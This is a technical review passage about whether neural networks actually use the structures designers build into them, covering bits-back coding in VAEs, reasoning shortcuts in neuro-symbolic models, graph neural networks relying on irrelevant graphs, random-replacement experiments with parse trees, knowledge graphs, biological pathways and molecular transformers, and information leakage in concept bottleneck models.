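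They treat $-\mathcal L(x)$ as the length of a message. A sender transmits $z$ first and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct $x$. Many codes suit the same image, so the sender can let the bits of a second message decide which of them to use. Once the receiver has $x$, running the same encoder reveals $q(z\mid x)$, and the choice of $z$ then reveals the second message. The sender therefore gets some of the cost of $z$ back, which is why the scheme is called bits-back coding. The average net length is

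$$-\mathcal L(x)=-\log p(x)+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\right)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that follows from the prior and the decoder. Encoders in practice only approximate it, and the last term is the extra message length that results. Bits-back coding also works in practice as a compression method. *Random Cycle Coding* (2024) describes a version that stores the whole message in one large integer, which shrinks when the sender draws $z$ and grows when the sender encodes $x$ and $z$.

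Suppose a decoder can model a set of images perfectly without $z$, at an average of 100 bits per image. A code that carries 3 bits of information about the image lowers this to 97. If sending the code costs 10 bits and an exact encoder would get 7 back, the net price is 3 bits, and the total is again 100. An approximate encoder might get only 6.5 back:

$$97+10-6.5=100.5$$

Using the code saves 3 bits but adds 3.5, so the best solution is to ignore it. Ignoring it adds no approximation error, because the true posterior of an unused code is the prior, which an encoder can easily match.

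Whether a code helps depends on how well the decoder can model the data without one. Suppose an image has two pixels that are always the same colour, black or white with equal probability. A decoder that handles each pixel separately needs two bits without a code. A one-bit code for the colour reduces the total to one bit. An autoregressive decoder, which predicts the second pixel from the first, needs one bit for the first pixel and none for the second, so it reaches the same total without a code.

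Chen and colleagues turned this into a design method. They restricted the decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels, which is enough to predict texture but not the shape of a whole object, so information about shape has to go through $z$. This gives designers some control over what $z$ contains, but only by making the decoder less able to get the same information elsewhere.

A better encoder would not be enough. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, showed how to shrink the number of extra bits due to approximation toward zero. In the 100-bit example, that would bring the total with the code down to 100, the same as ignoring it. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) proposes training with a total that includes the bits for the code whether or not the autoregressive decoder uses it.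 Using the code can then only shorten the rest of the message, even if the decoder is perfect.

The bits-back argument describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. Chen and colleagues therefore still used practical tricks, such as phasing in the KL penalty, to keep the code from collapsing early for reasons unrelated to the optimum.

### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

Designers can make every decision depend on a layer of named concepts, so that the network cannot bypass it. Training may still give those concepts meanings that differ from their names.

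In a typical neuro-symbolic system, a neural network extracts concepts from an image, such as "red light", and a fixed logical rule turns them into a label, such as "stop". Training examples usually include the correct label but not the correct concepts, because annotating concepts is expensive. The system can therefore learn to predict labels accurately and obey the rule while using the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem, known as reasoning shortcuts.

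In the smallest case, the input is two images that each show a 0 or a 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. One shared encoder turns each image into a bit, and a fixed rule computes the XOR of the two bits. There are only four possible encoders:

| Encoder | Images 0, 0 | Images 0, 1 | Images 1, 0 | Images 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (intended) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
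| Flip (reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, so the identity and the flip both fit perfectly. The table covers every possible input, so more examples can't tell them apart, and the loss doesn't favor the intended one.

Sharing the encoder removes most of the ambiguity. A network that reads both images together could map each of the four pairs of digits to any of the four pairs of bits, which makes $4^4=256$ mappings. To fit the labels, it only has to send matching pairs to matching pairs and differing pairs to differing pairs. That leaves two choices for each pair, so $2^4=16$ mappings fit, of which 15 are shortcuts. With the shared encoder, the only shortcut left is the flip. Replacing XOR with ordinary addition rules that out too, because the flip would turn 0 + 0 = 0 into 1 + 1 = 2.

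Marconato and colleagues also describe a self-driving car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the right decision every time, but its explanation is wrong when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

The error becomes dangerous when the rule changes. If engineers reused the network in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. Formal verification could also miss the problem, because a proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active does not cover pedestrians that the network classifies as red lights.

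The logical rule works as intended here, but it guarantees only that the system's decisions agree with its own concepts, not that those concepts match what is on the road. Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts appear in many neuro-symbolic benchmarks, but that it is hard to estimate how common they are in real applications.

### When the rule fixes the meaning

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on the rule, the training examples, the mappings the network can represent and the loss. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that if even one label in the data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts, a network with no limits on the mappings it can represent can predict every label correctly while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large.

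The number of shortcuts can be very large. Suppose the car has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and may go only if the first is true and the other two are false. One of the eight combinations then means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". If all eight occur in training, an unrestricted network can map each "stop" combination to any of the seven and still get every label right. This allows $7^7=823{,}543$ mappings, only one of which is intended.

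A network can also blend several shortcuts, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" some probability each. According to Marconato and colleagues, Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that for common probabilistic systems, ruling out every all-or-nothing shortcut also rules out the blends. In the same year, He and Li showed that labels are enough to learn the concepts if and only if the constraints have a single solution.

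Wang and colleagues had found a weaker sufficient condition for shared encoders in 2023. When all $k$ inputs contain the same symbol, different symbols must give different labels. Addition meets this condition, since a pair of 3s gives 6 and a pair of 5s gives 10, but XOR does not, since it gives 0 for any matching pair. Under this condition, the concept error is at most on the order of the label error to the power $1/k$. With two inputs and a label error of 1%, this bound is around 10%, up to a constant. The bound is loose because a rare misreading reliably changes the label only when it affects both inputs in the same way, which happens much less often than a single misreading.

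*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines whether the constraints alone determine what each output means. In one example, a network has to assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outputs, using each digit once. The only other constraints are that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy all the constraints, but only one is intended.

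Takemura and colleagues prove that swapping any two digits in a shortcut-free task must break the constraints, but that meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a task is free of shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Any swap breaks the rule, yet the rotated assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy it. They also show that deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They provide a solver-based program that finds any shortcuts and adds constraints until none are left.

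### Remedies for shortcuts

More varied examples can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. If the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read the 5 correctly, and the first equation then determines the 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3 and, through 3 + 2 = 5, the 2.

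A second task on the same images may help less than it seems to. If the network must also output whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend multiplication instead and state that it leaves only the intended reading, but this isn't quite right in their two-equation example, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product.

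Designers can also change the rule. For example, they could add that a red and a green light can't be on together. This would expose a network that reports a pedestrian as a red light, but only if the data include scenes with a pedestrian in front of a green light. For addition, designers can't add a rule without changing the task.

Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This penalises merging two digits into one concept, because the concept would no longer determine which digit to draw. Reconstruction cannot remove the flip in the XOR task, because a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1 and a 1 whenever it is 0.

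Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy, but a flexible network may still get them wrong in unlabelled combinations. A less laborious version labels a few examples of each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to them. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, this removes as many all-or-nothing shortcuts as full labelling. In the review's comparison, both methods prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and simple visual logic tasks. On a dataset of real driving scenes, neither these methods nor the two others that researchers had tried there prevented all shortcuts.

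*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports that tying each network output to a single logical statement significantly reduces shortcuts on digit tasks. One of these tasks provides only the equations 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three readings of the digits satisfy these equations, two of them wrong. In the paper's worked example, however, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read exactly 2 and 3, in that order, and the rule for 6 requires 2 and 4. These rules are enough to exclude the two wrong readings, so the improvement may not come only from how the outputs connect to the logic.

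Takemura and Inoue also study a rule that a network can satisfy without using it. They removed the labels from all images of 6s and supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The rule then never applies, and the network learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

### Graphs that training uses although they are irrelevant

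Training can also make a network depend on structure it should ignore. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2024) studies message-passing networks with separate weights for a node's own features and for the sum of its neighbours' features. Such a network ignores the graph when the neighbour weights are zero. This is sometimes the right solution, for instance when predicting a molecule's mass, which depends on its atoms but not on the bonds between them.

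Their proof covers a linear network with one layer that adds up all the nodes at the end. If $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its number of neighbours, the output is

$$f=w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i d_i x_i$$

The factor $d_i$ appears because node $i$ contributes to each neighbour's sum. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features and does not depend on the edges.

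Suppose all training graphs are regular, meaning that every node has the same number of neighbours, $r$. The output then simplifies to $(w_1+r w_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$, so many combinations of $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the same predictions. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent on such a network tends toward the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a given margin. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that this leads to $w_2=r w_1$.

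For example, suppose each node has one feature and five neighbours, and the combined weight $w_1+5w_2$ has to be 1. A network that ignores the graph has $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, so its squared weights sum to 1. Gradient descent tends toward $w_1=1/26$ and $w_2=5/26$, whose squares sum to only $1/26$. The network relies mostly on the neighbour weight $w_2$ because that achieves the same output with smaller weights.

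This is harmless as long as the graphs are regular. In a star graph, one central node connects to all the others, which have no other neighbours. With 20 nodes, the centre's feature has a total weight of $1/26+19\times 5/26=96/26$, while every other node's has $6/26$. The centre counts 16 times as much as any other node, although all should count equally. As the star grows, the centre alone determines the network's answer, which then has almost nothing to do with the correct one. According to the theorem, there are two distributions of graphs, with the same node features, such that a network trained on infinite data from one has an error of at least 25% on the other.

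The infinite data all come from the first distribution, where the network makes no errors. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that adding data from other distributions would help. Training on star graphs, for example, would penalise the solution that fails on them.

A companion theorem guarantees that a network trained on regular graphs has zero error on regular graphs with a different number of neighbours per node, since all nodes still count equally. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues checked both theorems with a network trained on graphs of 20 nodes with five neighbours each. It correctly classified every test graph that was regular or had independently random edges. Accuracy fell to between 93% and 98% on graphs with a few highly connected nodes, and to 76% on star graphs.

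They also tested nonlinear networks on graphs of the same kind as the training graphs. Each graph had 20 nodes with 128 random features and random edges, and the label depended only on the sum of the features. The network was 94.5% accurate when trained with the edges and 97.5% accurate when trained without them. Among several types of graph, regular ones gave the best results at every training set size. The networks trained on regular graphs used the edges, since their neighbour weights were larger than the weights for each node's own features.

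The best solution is unknown for real data, but comparing results with those from empty graphs is still informative. On a dataset of enzymes, the same kind of network was 58.2% accurate with the original graphs, while a model without any graph was 64.2% accurate. On a dataset of proteins, the accuracies were 73.1% and 74.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The team then made the graphs more regular by adding edges between nodes with few neighbours, and marked these edges so that the network could distinguish them from the original ones. Average performance improved for all four network designs on all 11 datasets, although many of the gains were small. On proteins it rose to 75.5%, which suggests that the original graph contained useful information that the network had not used. On enzymes it rose to 61.0%, still below the model without a graph. The extra edges also shorten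 the routes between distant nodes, so greater regularity may not be the only reason for the gains.

### When training should make a network use its structure

The proofs suggest that a network can ignore structure that is relevant to its task and use structure that isn't. Training favours the solution with the lowest total loss on the training data, counting explicit penalties and the optimiser's tendency toward small weights. The VAE's code can hold real information about the image and still go unused, because the decoder can get that information in a way that adds less to the total loss. The network uses the irrelevant graph, which adds nothing to the prediction, because it helps keep the weights small.

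Strengthening the rest of a network should therefore make it rely less on a structure that carries a penalty, while blocking other paths should make it rely on the structure more. Forcing all information through a named layer should make the network use that layer, but the names will be accurate only if the rule, the data and the loss exclude other meanings. Concept bottleneck models, which predict through a layer of human-readable concepts, face the same ambiguity when nobody labels the concepts. A structure that looks much the same in every training example is especially suspect, because a network that depends on it in the wrong way can then fit the data just as well.

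These expectations are less certain than the theorems, which assume perfect optimisation, a network that can represent almost any mapping, or a single linear layer.

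## Experiments that replace or remove the supplied structure

Proofs about training cover simplified networks, so researchers also test real ones. The simplest experiment is a replacement test.

### How a replacement test works

A fair test of a supplied structure changes its content but keeps its form. Suppose a network reads the activity of 1,000 genes through a layer of 100 units. Each unit stands for a biological process and reads only the 30 genes that take part in it, so the layer has 3,000 connections, where a fully connected layer would have 100,000. If this network beats the fully connected one, the reason may be the biology, or it may be that a network with fewer weights is less likely to memorise its training examples. A fair comparison uses a rival network whose units also read 30 genes each, but chosen at random.

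Adding a network without any structure splits the benefit into two parts. If $A$ stands for accuracy,

$$A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{random}})+(A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket measures what the content adds. The second measures what the form adds, such as sparsity (having few connections) or extra layers.

Researchers can test whether a network needs the true structure by retraining it with a random one. To test whether a trained network relies on the true structure, they can substitute the random one without retraining. A drop in accuracy in this second test is ambiguous, since the network may fail only because it was not trained on such inputs.

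### Sentence trees

In the late 2010s, many language researchers built networks that combine words in the order given by a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. The order can affect the meaning. In "I saw the man with the telescope", joining "the man" to "with the telescope" first implies that the man had the telescope, while joining "saw" to "the man" first implies that the speaker used it.

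*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced the parse trees with trees that ignore grammar. A balanced tree repeatedly splits the sentence in half. A left-branching tree merges the first two words and then adds the others one at a time, and a right-branching tree does the same from the end. The team trained networks on ten tasks, from sorting news by topic to translating English into Chinese, and averaged five runs of each. In the stronger version of the model, which also reads the words in order before it builds the tree, balanced trees beat parse trees on seven tasks, tied on one and lost on two. Most differences were below one point.

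The largest gap appeared when the network had to compress a sentence into one vector and then write it out again. On a scale where 100 is a perfect copy, right-branching trees scored 80.4, balanced trees 76.0 and parse trees 72.9. A network that read the words in both directions, without a tree, scored 67.0.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the distance between each word and the final vector. Sentences in this task averaged 34 words. In a right-branching tree of that size, the first word passes through one merge and the last through 33. The network generates its output from left to right, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and it helps if the final vector preserves the first words best. In a balanced tree, every word passes through five or six merges, so none is far from the final vector. The networks did use their trees, but for the short and long paths they provided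 rather than as a description of grammar.

Other networks learned to build their own trees from training on the task alone. Some outperformed networks that used parse trees, which raised hopes that they had discovered a better grammar. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman trained two such models to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, 2017). The better model got 69.5% right in its best run, compared with 68.1% for a similar network that had learned to parse and 69.1% for an ordinary sequential network.

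The model's trees resembled no grammar known to the researchers. They scored 19.0 for agreement with trees drawn by linguists, where 100 means identical, while random trees scored 21.3. Trees from two training runs of the same model agreed with each other at 49.9, compared with 73.2 for the network that had learned to parse. The model still showed some regularities. It joined a negation such as "not" to the next word about 67% of the time, and it joined the first two words in 77% of sentences, which produced units like "Kings frequently". The other model was far more consistent, but only because it almost always built left-branching trees, which reduced it to processing words one after another.

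Williams and colleagues also replaced a parser's trees with balanced and random ones. The same type of network scored 68.2% with the parser's trees, 68.2% with balanced trees and 68.0% with random trees. Without a component that read the whole sentence in order before any merging, the scores were 67.6%, 66.5% and 66.2%. The grammar in the parser's trees seems to have helped a little once the network lost this other way to learn how words relate to their neighbours, which fits the idea that the trees were largely redundant. The gap is small, though, and each figure is the best of five runs.

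### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as "child – at location – classroom". Designers attached these graphs to language models to help the models answer commonsense questions, and hoped that the links with the most attention would explain the answers.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained knowledge-graph-augmented models with the true graph, froze their weights and then altered the entire graph. They altered it using four simple rules and a program that learned which changes to make. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one of their two question-answering models on two sets of questions.

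| Graph during the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate model) | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Original | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| Labels swapped between links | 67.3 | 53.4 |
| Each label replaced by the least plausible one | 67.6 | 52.2 |
| Links moved to unrelated concepts | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| Labels chosen by the learned program | 67.7 | 55.5 |

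On OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changed even when only ten links remained in the whole graph, so the graph's content can't explain most of the six-point advantage over the model without a graph. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, and accuracy was still 66.4%. Training with a graph may have improved the part of the model that reads the text, or the model without a graph may have trained less well for unrelated reasons.

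On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple rules eliminated the benefit of the graph, so the model did depend on it. The dataset's questions were built from the same knowledge graph, which may be why the links mattered more there.

The learned program could choose only among the least plausible labels, and it earned a reward when the model's answers stayed close to the correct ones. It preserved 2.1 of the 3.8 points that the graph had added, which shows that a graph can look like nonsense to people and still help the model. This doesn't mean that the model tolerates damage in general, because the program searched for changes that would do little harm.

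The team also tested systems that recommend music and films. For music, they measured how often a system ranked something the user liked above something else, where guessing gives 50%. One system scored 56.0% with the original graph, 55.9% when every item had random neighbours, and 51.0% with nearly all links deleted. This suggests that the system needed items to have neighbours, but that it made little difference which neighbours they had. Deleting links lowered another system's score from 56.2% to 46.0%. Losing information should only lower a score to about 50%, so the nearly empty graph probably led to wrong rankings because the network had not been trained on such graphs.

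The explanations did poorly even with the original graph. Three people rated the usefulness of the links the model had attended to most on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was about 0.1 for both the original and the altered graph. The raters often disagreed, but their scores don't support the idea that attention over the graph explains the answers.

### Biological pathways

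A pathway is a group of genes and other molecules that work together in a biological process. Many medical neural networks have a layer in which each unit receives input only from the genes in one pathway. Designers expect this to improve predictions when there is data from only a few patients, and to produce units that biologists can interpret.

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested 15 published models that use biological pathways to predict outcomes such as cancer survival, drug response or Alzheimer's disease. They replaced the pathway connections with random ones, kept the number of connections per unit the same, and ran each version on 20 random splits of the data. The randomised version did significantly better for three models, and there was no significant difference for the other 12.

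Even the three significant differences were small. The drug-response model's predictions explained 80.6% of the variation, up from 80.1%. The design probably favoured the real pathways slightly, because the researchers took the training settings from the original models or tuned them with the real pathways in place. For five of the models, they also drew 30 new sets of random connections, which showed that the first set had not performed unusually well by chance.

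The test could still have missed small benefits from using real pathways. One model, PASNet, predicts whether a cancer patient will survive for a long or short time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.600 with real pathways and 0.608 with random ones. The standard deviation between runs was almost 0.07, so the test might not have detected a 0.01 advantage for the real pathways.

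The paper's title credits sparsity, but equal scores show only that the choice of genes didn't matter. To test whether sparsity helps, Caranzano and colleagues varied the number of connections in five models, removing between 60% and 99% at random. Pathways usually remove 97% to 99%. In two models, another level of sparsity worked significantly better than the level set by the pathways, and in the other three the differences weren't significant. Pathways therefore don't seem to supply an ideal sparsity either. The researchers compared the levels on the test data after the fact, so the best level looks somewhat better than it would on new patients.

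In a model that predicts whether a cancer will return, 21 of the 100 genes and other features that the network relied on most had known links to tumours. When the pathways were randomised, 20 did, and the predictions were just as good. A network can therefore find relevant genes without the real pathways. Finding them is no evidence that a unit named after a pathway represents that pathway, because the units in the randomised network could have the same names.

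### Graphs described to language models

Researchers have since connected graphs to large language models. In a text-attributed graph, each node has a text. For example, the nodes might be scientific papers with their abstracts, and the edges might be citations. A common task is to assign each paper to a field.

*When Structure Doesn't Help* (Xu, You and Ma, 2025) compares three ways to present a node to a 7-billion-parameter language model. A structured template arranges the neighbours as a tree and adds numbers that encode each position in it. A simpler version lists randomly chosen neighbours in no order, and the simplest gives only the node's own text. The table shows the percentage of nodes the model classified correctly.

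| Dataset | Structured template | Unordered neighbours | Own text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| Pubmed (papers) | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| School (web pages) | 66.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 |
| Roman Empire (Wikipedia) | 48.6 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 41.0 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Average | 69.5 | 74.5 | 75.3 |

The node's own text accounts for most of the performance. Its lead in the average comes from the School dataset, and without School the averages are 70.1, 73.0 and 72.1. On Cora and Citeseer, the neighbours' texts add about three points.

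Xu and colleagues call the unordered list structure-free, but the graph still determines which texts it contains. The language model therefore seems to benefit from the related texts the graph supplies, but to gain little or nothing from a description of how they connect. On two larger datasets, the template and the unordered list also did equally well, while the node's own text alone scored one to four points lower. A model with 13 billion parameters didn't make better use of the template either.

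The team also tested adapters, small networks that turn the nodes into vectors for the language model to read. An adapter that handled every node separately classified 76.3% correctly on average, while three kinds of graph network reached between 67.1% and 68.2%. Most of the gap came from School and Roman Empire, where connected nodes usually belong to different classes, so mixing their information can blur the distinction. Some of the graph networks also trained unreliably, with a standard deviation between runs as high as 22 percentage points on Roman Empire. Graph networks can also overfit to irrelevant edges, so a poor result with a graph does not prove that the graph contains nothing useful.

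Citation links tend to follow from what papers are about, but bonds are part of what a molecule is. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the adapter test on three sets of molecules, each with a yes-or-no question. On one set, the adapter without a graph tied with the best graph network at 59.0%. On another, it scored 54.6% and the best graph network scored 60.3%. Because these scores are so low, the comparison is weak evidence about what a competent model would need.

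The task in the third set is to predict whether a molecule acts against HIV, and all the adapters scored between 96.8% and 96.9%. Only a few percent of the molecules in that set are active, so a model could get nearly the same score by always predicting that a molecule is inactive. Xu and colleagues suggest that many current benchmarks may not require reasoning about structure.

### Removing the graph from a molecular model

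Researchers can also leave a structure out and see whether the network builds something similar. Models that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms usually start from a graph, in which the designer connects every pair of atoms closer together than a cutoff, typically 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer without such a graph. It received each atom's type and coordinates and the molecule's overall charge and spin, and every atom could attend to every other. The training data came from quantum-mechanical calculations.

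In the trained network, attention between atoms decreased with distance, although nothing in the design required this. It fell roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers and roughly as $1/r$ in later layers, where $r$ is the distance between two atoms. These patterns match how electrostatic force and electrostatic energy, respectively, fall with distance. In the early layers, attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the same range that designers choose by hand.

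An attention head can produce such a pattern in a simple way. If it gives each pair of atoms the score $-cr^2$, the softmax makes attention proportional to $e^{-cr^2}$. Several heads with different values of $c$ can then approximate an inverse power, because

$$\frac{1}{r^2}=\int_0^\infty e^{-tr^2}\,dt$$

Kreiman and colleagues present this as an illustration of what attention can represent, not as a proof that training finds it.

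The learned pattern was more flexible than a fixed cutoff. For each atom, the team measured the radius that contained 90% of its attention. In the early layers this radius was nearly the same for all atoms, but in later layers it grew for atoms far from the rest of the molecule. Some heads behaved quite differently from the average. One attended almost only to the nearest atom, and another attended more to atoms further away.

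To test whether the resemblance to physics was a coincidence, the team also trained transformers on artificial energies that followed a law they had chosen, in which each pair of atoms had energy $1/r^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ equal to 1, 2 or 4. The exponent of the learned attention rose with the true exponent ($R^2=0.98$). The learned exponents were far from the true values with small models and little data. They came closer with larger models and more data but remained somewhat too low.

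This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because changing the law in the data changed the attention pattern. But three exponents are few for a correlation, and the experiment did not test whether the predictions depend on that pattern.

The team then compared a transformer of 1 billion parameters, which uses no graph, with eSEN, a graph network of 6 million parameters that has a fixed cutoff and built-in rotational symmetry. Both trained on the same 4 million examples with about the same amount of computation. The transformer predicted energy more accurately, with an average error of 118 millielectronvolts (meV) against 130 for eSEN. It predicted forces less accurately, with an error of 18.4 meV per ångström against 13.0, which is 41% larger.

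Training restored some of the physics that the transformer's design left out. The training data included rotated copies of the molecules, and the transformer learned to rotate its predicted forces almost exactly with the molecule. The graph network does not need rotated copies because its design guarantees this symmetry. In simulations of moving molecules, the total energy drifted when a version of the transformer predicted forces directly. The drift disappeared when the team trained the model to calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, which restores a physical constraint.

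### The same prior in starting weights and in a mask

Training can also erase a structure that the designer supplied. In the two-input puzzle that Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, a helpful attention pattern survived training when it was supplied through a learnable mask, but not when it was supplied through the starting weights.

Before training on the puzzle, the structured starting weights and the mask produced attention equally close to the intended pattern, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0007, so the starting weights did not contain a poorer copy of it. After about a ninth of the training, attention in the networks with structured starting weights had moved 2.8 from where it began, whereas attention in the networks with the mask had moved only 0.05 by the end.

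The mask lasted because of how the team built it. A mask value $m$ adds $\log\sigma(m)$ to the attention score, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The researchers started useful connections at $m=20$ and unwanted ones at $m=-20$. The difference between the added scores is then

$$\log\sigma(20)-\log\sigma(-20)=20$$

The mask is formally a soft prior, but at this strength it behaves almost like a hard constraint. If the scores are otherwise equal, a useful connection gets $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as much attention as an unwanted one. Training can hardly change this through the mask itself, because a small change in a connection's mask value $m$ changes its share of the attention, $p$, in proportion to $p(1-p)\,\sigma(-m)$. This product is tiny for a useful connection because $\sigma(-20)$ is about two billionths, and for an unwanted one because $p$ is tiny.

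Weaker masks failed on the puzzle. With mask values of 5 and −5, the networks got every unseen case wrong, even though a useful connection still starts with about 148 times as much attention as an unwanted one. With 10 and −10 they got 59% right on average, and with 20 and −20 they got every case right. Some other logic tasks needed weaker masks, so the strength required depends on the task.

Networks with the mask also needed less data. Ma and colleagues trained networks to multiply three-digit numbers using 3% of the million possible problems. On the remaining problems, the networks with the mask got 77.5% of the answers completely right, compared with about 10% for those with structured starting weights and 6.5% for ordinary transformers. All the methods improved with more examples, much as the molecular transformer came closer to the true law with more data. A structure may therefore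 be very useful when a network has a few thousand examples, even if it seems unnecessary with millions.

A prior in the starting weights can still help somewhat. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, an ordinary transformer classified 77.3% correctly. Starting weights that favoured nearby parts of the picture raised this to 79.6%, a fixed mask to 79.8% and a learnable mask to 82.1%. The designers' pattern is only roughly right for pictures, which may be why letting training adjust it helped.

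### What equal accuracy can mean

When a network does equally well with the true structure and a random one, it may be ignoring the structure. Alternatively, the true structure may repeat information from the ordinary input, its sparsity or shape may be what improves accuracy, or the benchmark may be too easy to require it. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

Replacing the structure both during and after training can help distinguish a model that ignores the structure from one that uses it without needing it. Suppose one sentence model trains with parse trees and another with random trees, and both score 80%. Researchers then give the first model random trees without retraining it. If it still scores 80%, it ignores the grammar in its trees, at least on these sentences. If it falls to 60%, it probably relied on the parse trees, even though a model can reach 80%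 without them.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark is too easy by adding a task that no model can solve without the supplied structure. For a graph, the label could depend only on whether two nodes are connected. A model that succeeds on this task can use edges, so if it ignores them on the original benchmark, the benchmark can probably be solved without them. If the model fails the added task, it may score the same on the benchmark with and without edges because it can't use them.

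A random structure may also keep some of the information in the original. Random trees keep the words in order, and random pathways still pass on the activity of real genes. If the activity of thousands of genes rises and falls together, 30 random genes may carry much the same signal as the 30 in a pathway. The test then shows that the exact choice of genes is unimportant, but it doesn't show that the network could do without the information they carry.

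Average accuracy also hides failures on rare inputs. If the unseen case of the two-input puzzle made up one in a thousand test questions, the networks without the mask would score 99.9% and those with it 100%. Results in most of the experiments above vary by more than that from run to run, so a replacement test would not detect the difference. Designers who add a structure to handle rare emergencies need to test it on a set of such emergencies.

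## Experiments that look for unplanned channels around a constraint

Replacement tests measure how much a network gains from its structure. They cannot detect when a network uses the structure as intended but also sends other information through it. To find this hidden channel, researchers look for information that the structure should have kept out, or disturb the structure in ways that would affect the network only if that information were there. They have studied this most thoroughly in concept bottleneck models, where every prediction must pass through a layer of named concepts.

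### How a concept bottleneck works

In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder scores the input, such as a photograph of a bird, on each concept in a fixed list, which might include "black wings" and "long beak". A classifier then predicts the label, here the species, from these scores alone. Koh and colleagues gave the design its present form in 2020. Users can see which concepts a prediction is based on, and they can correct a wrong score and have the classifier predict again.

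The training data include correct concepts as well as correct species, so the reasoning shortcuts described earlier are less of a problem. In joint training, the whole network minimises

$$\text{loss}=\lambda\,L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{label}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors on the concepts count. In independent training, the encoder learns only to predict the concepts, and the classifier learns only from the true concepts. Designers also choose the form of a score, which can be binary (0 or 1), a probability between 0 and 1, or an unbounded number.

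### Why the bottleneck is wider than it looks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this training imposes only half of what a bottleneck needs. Let $X$ be the input, $C$ a concept and $Z$ its score. The concept loss pushes up $I(Z;C)$, the information that the score gives about the concept. If the score contains everything there is to know about the concept, it is *sufficient*. But it may contain more, and in the worst case it could encode the whole photograph and still predict the concept perfectly. A true bottleneck would also require

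$$I(Z;X\mid C)=0$$

This means that once the concept is known, the score provides no further information about the photograph. All photographs of birds with black wings would then produce the same distribution of scores.

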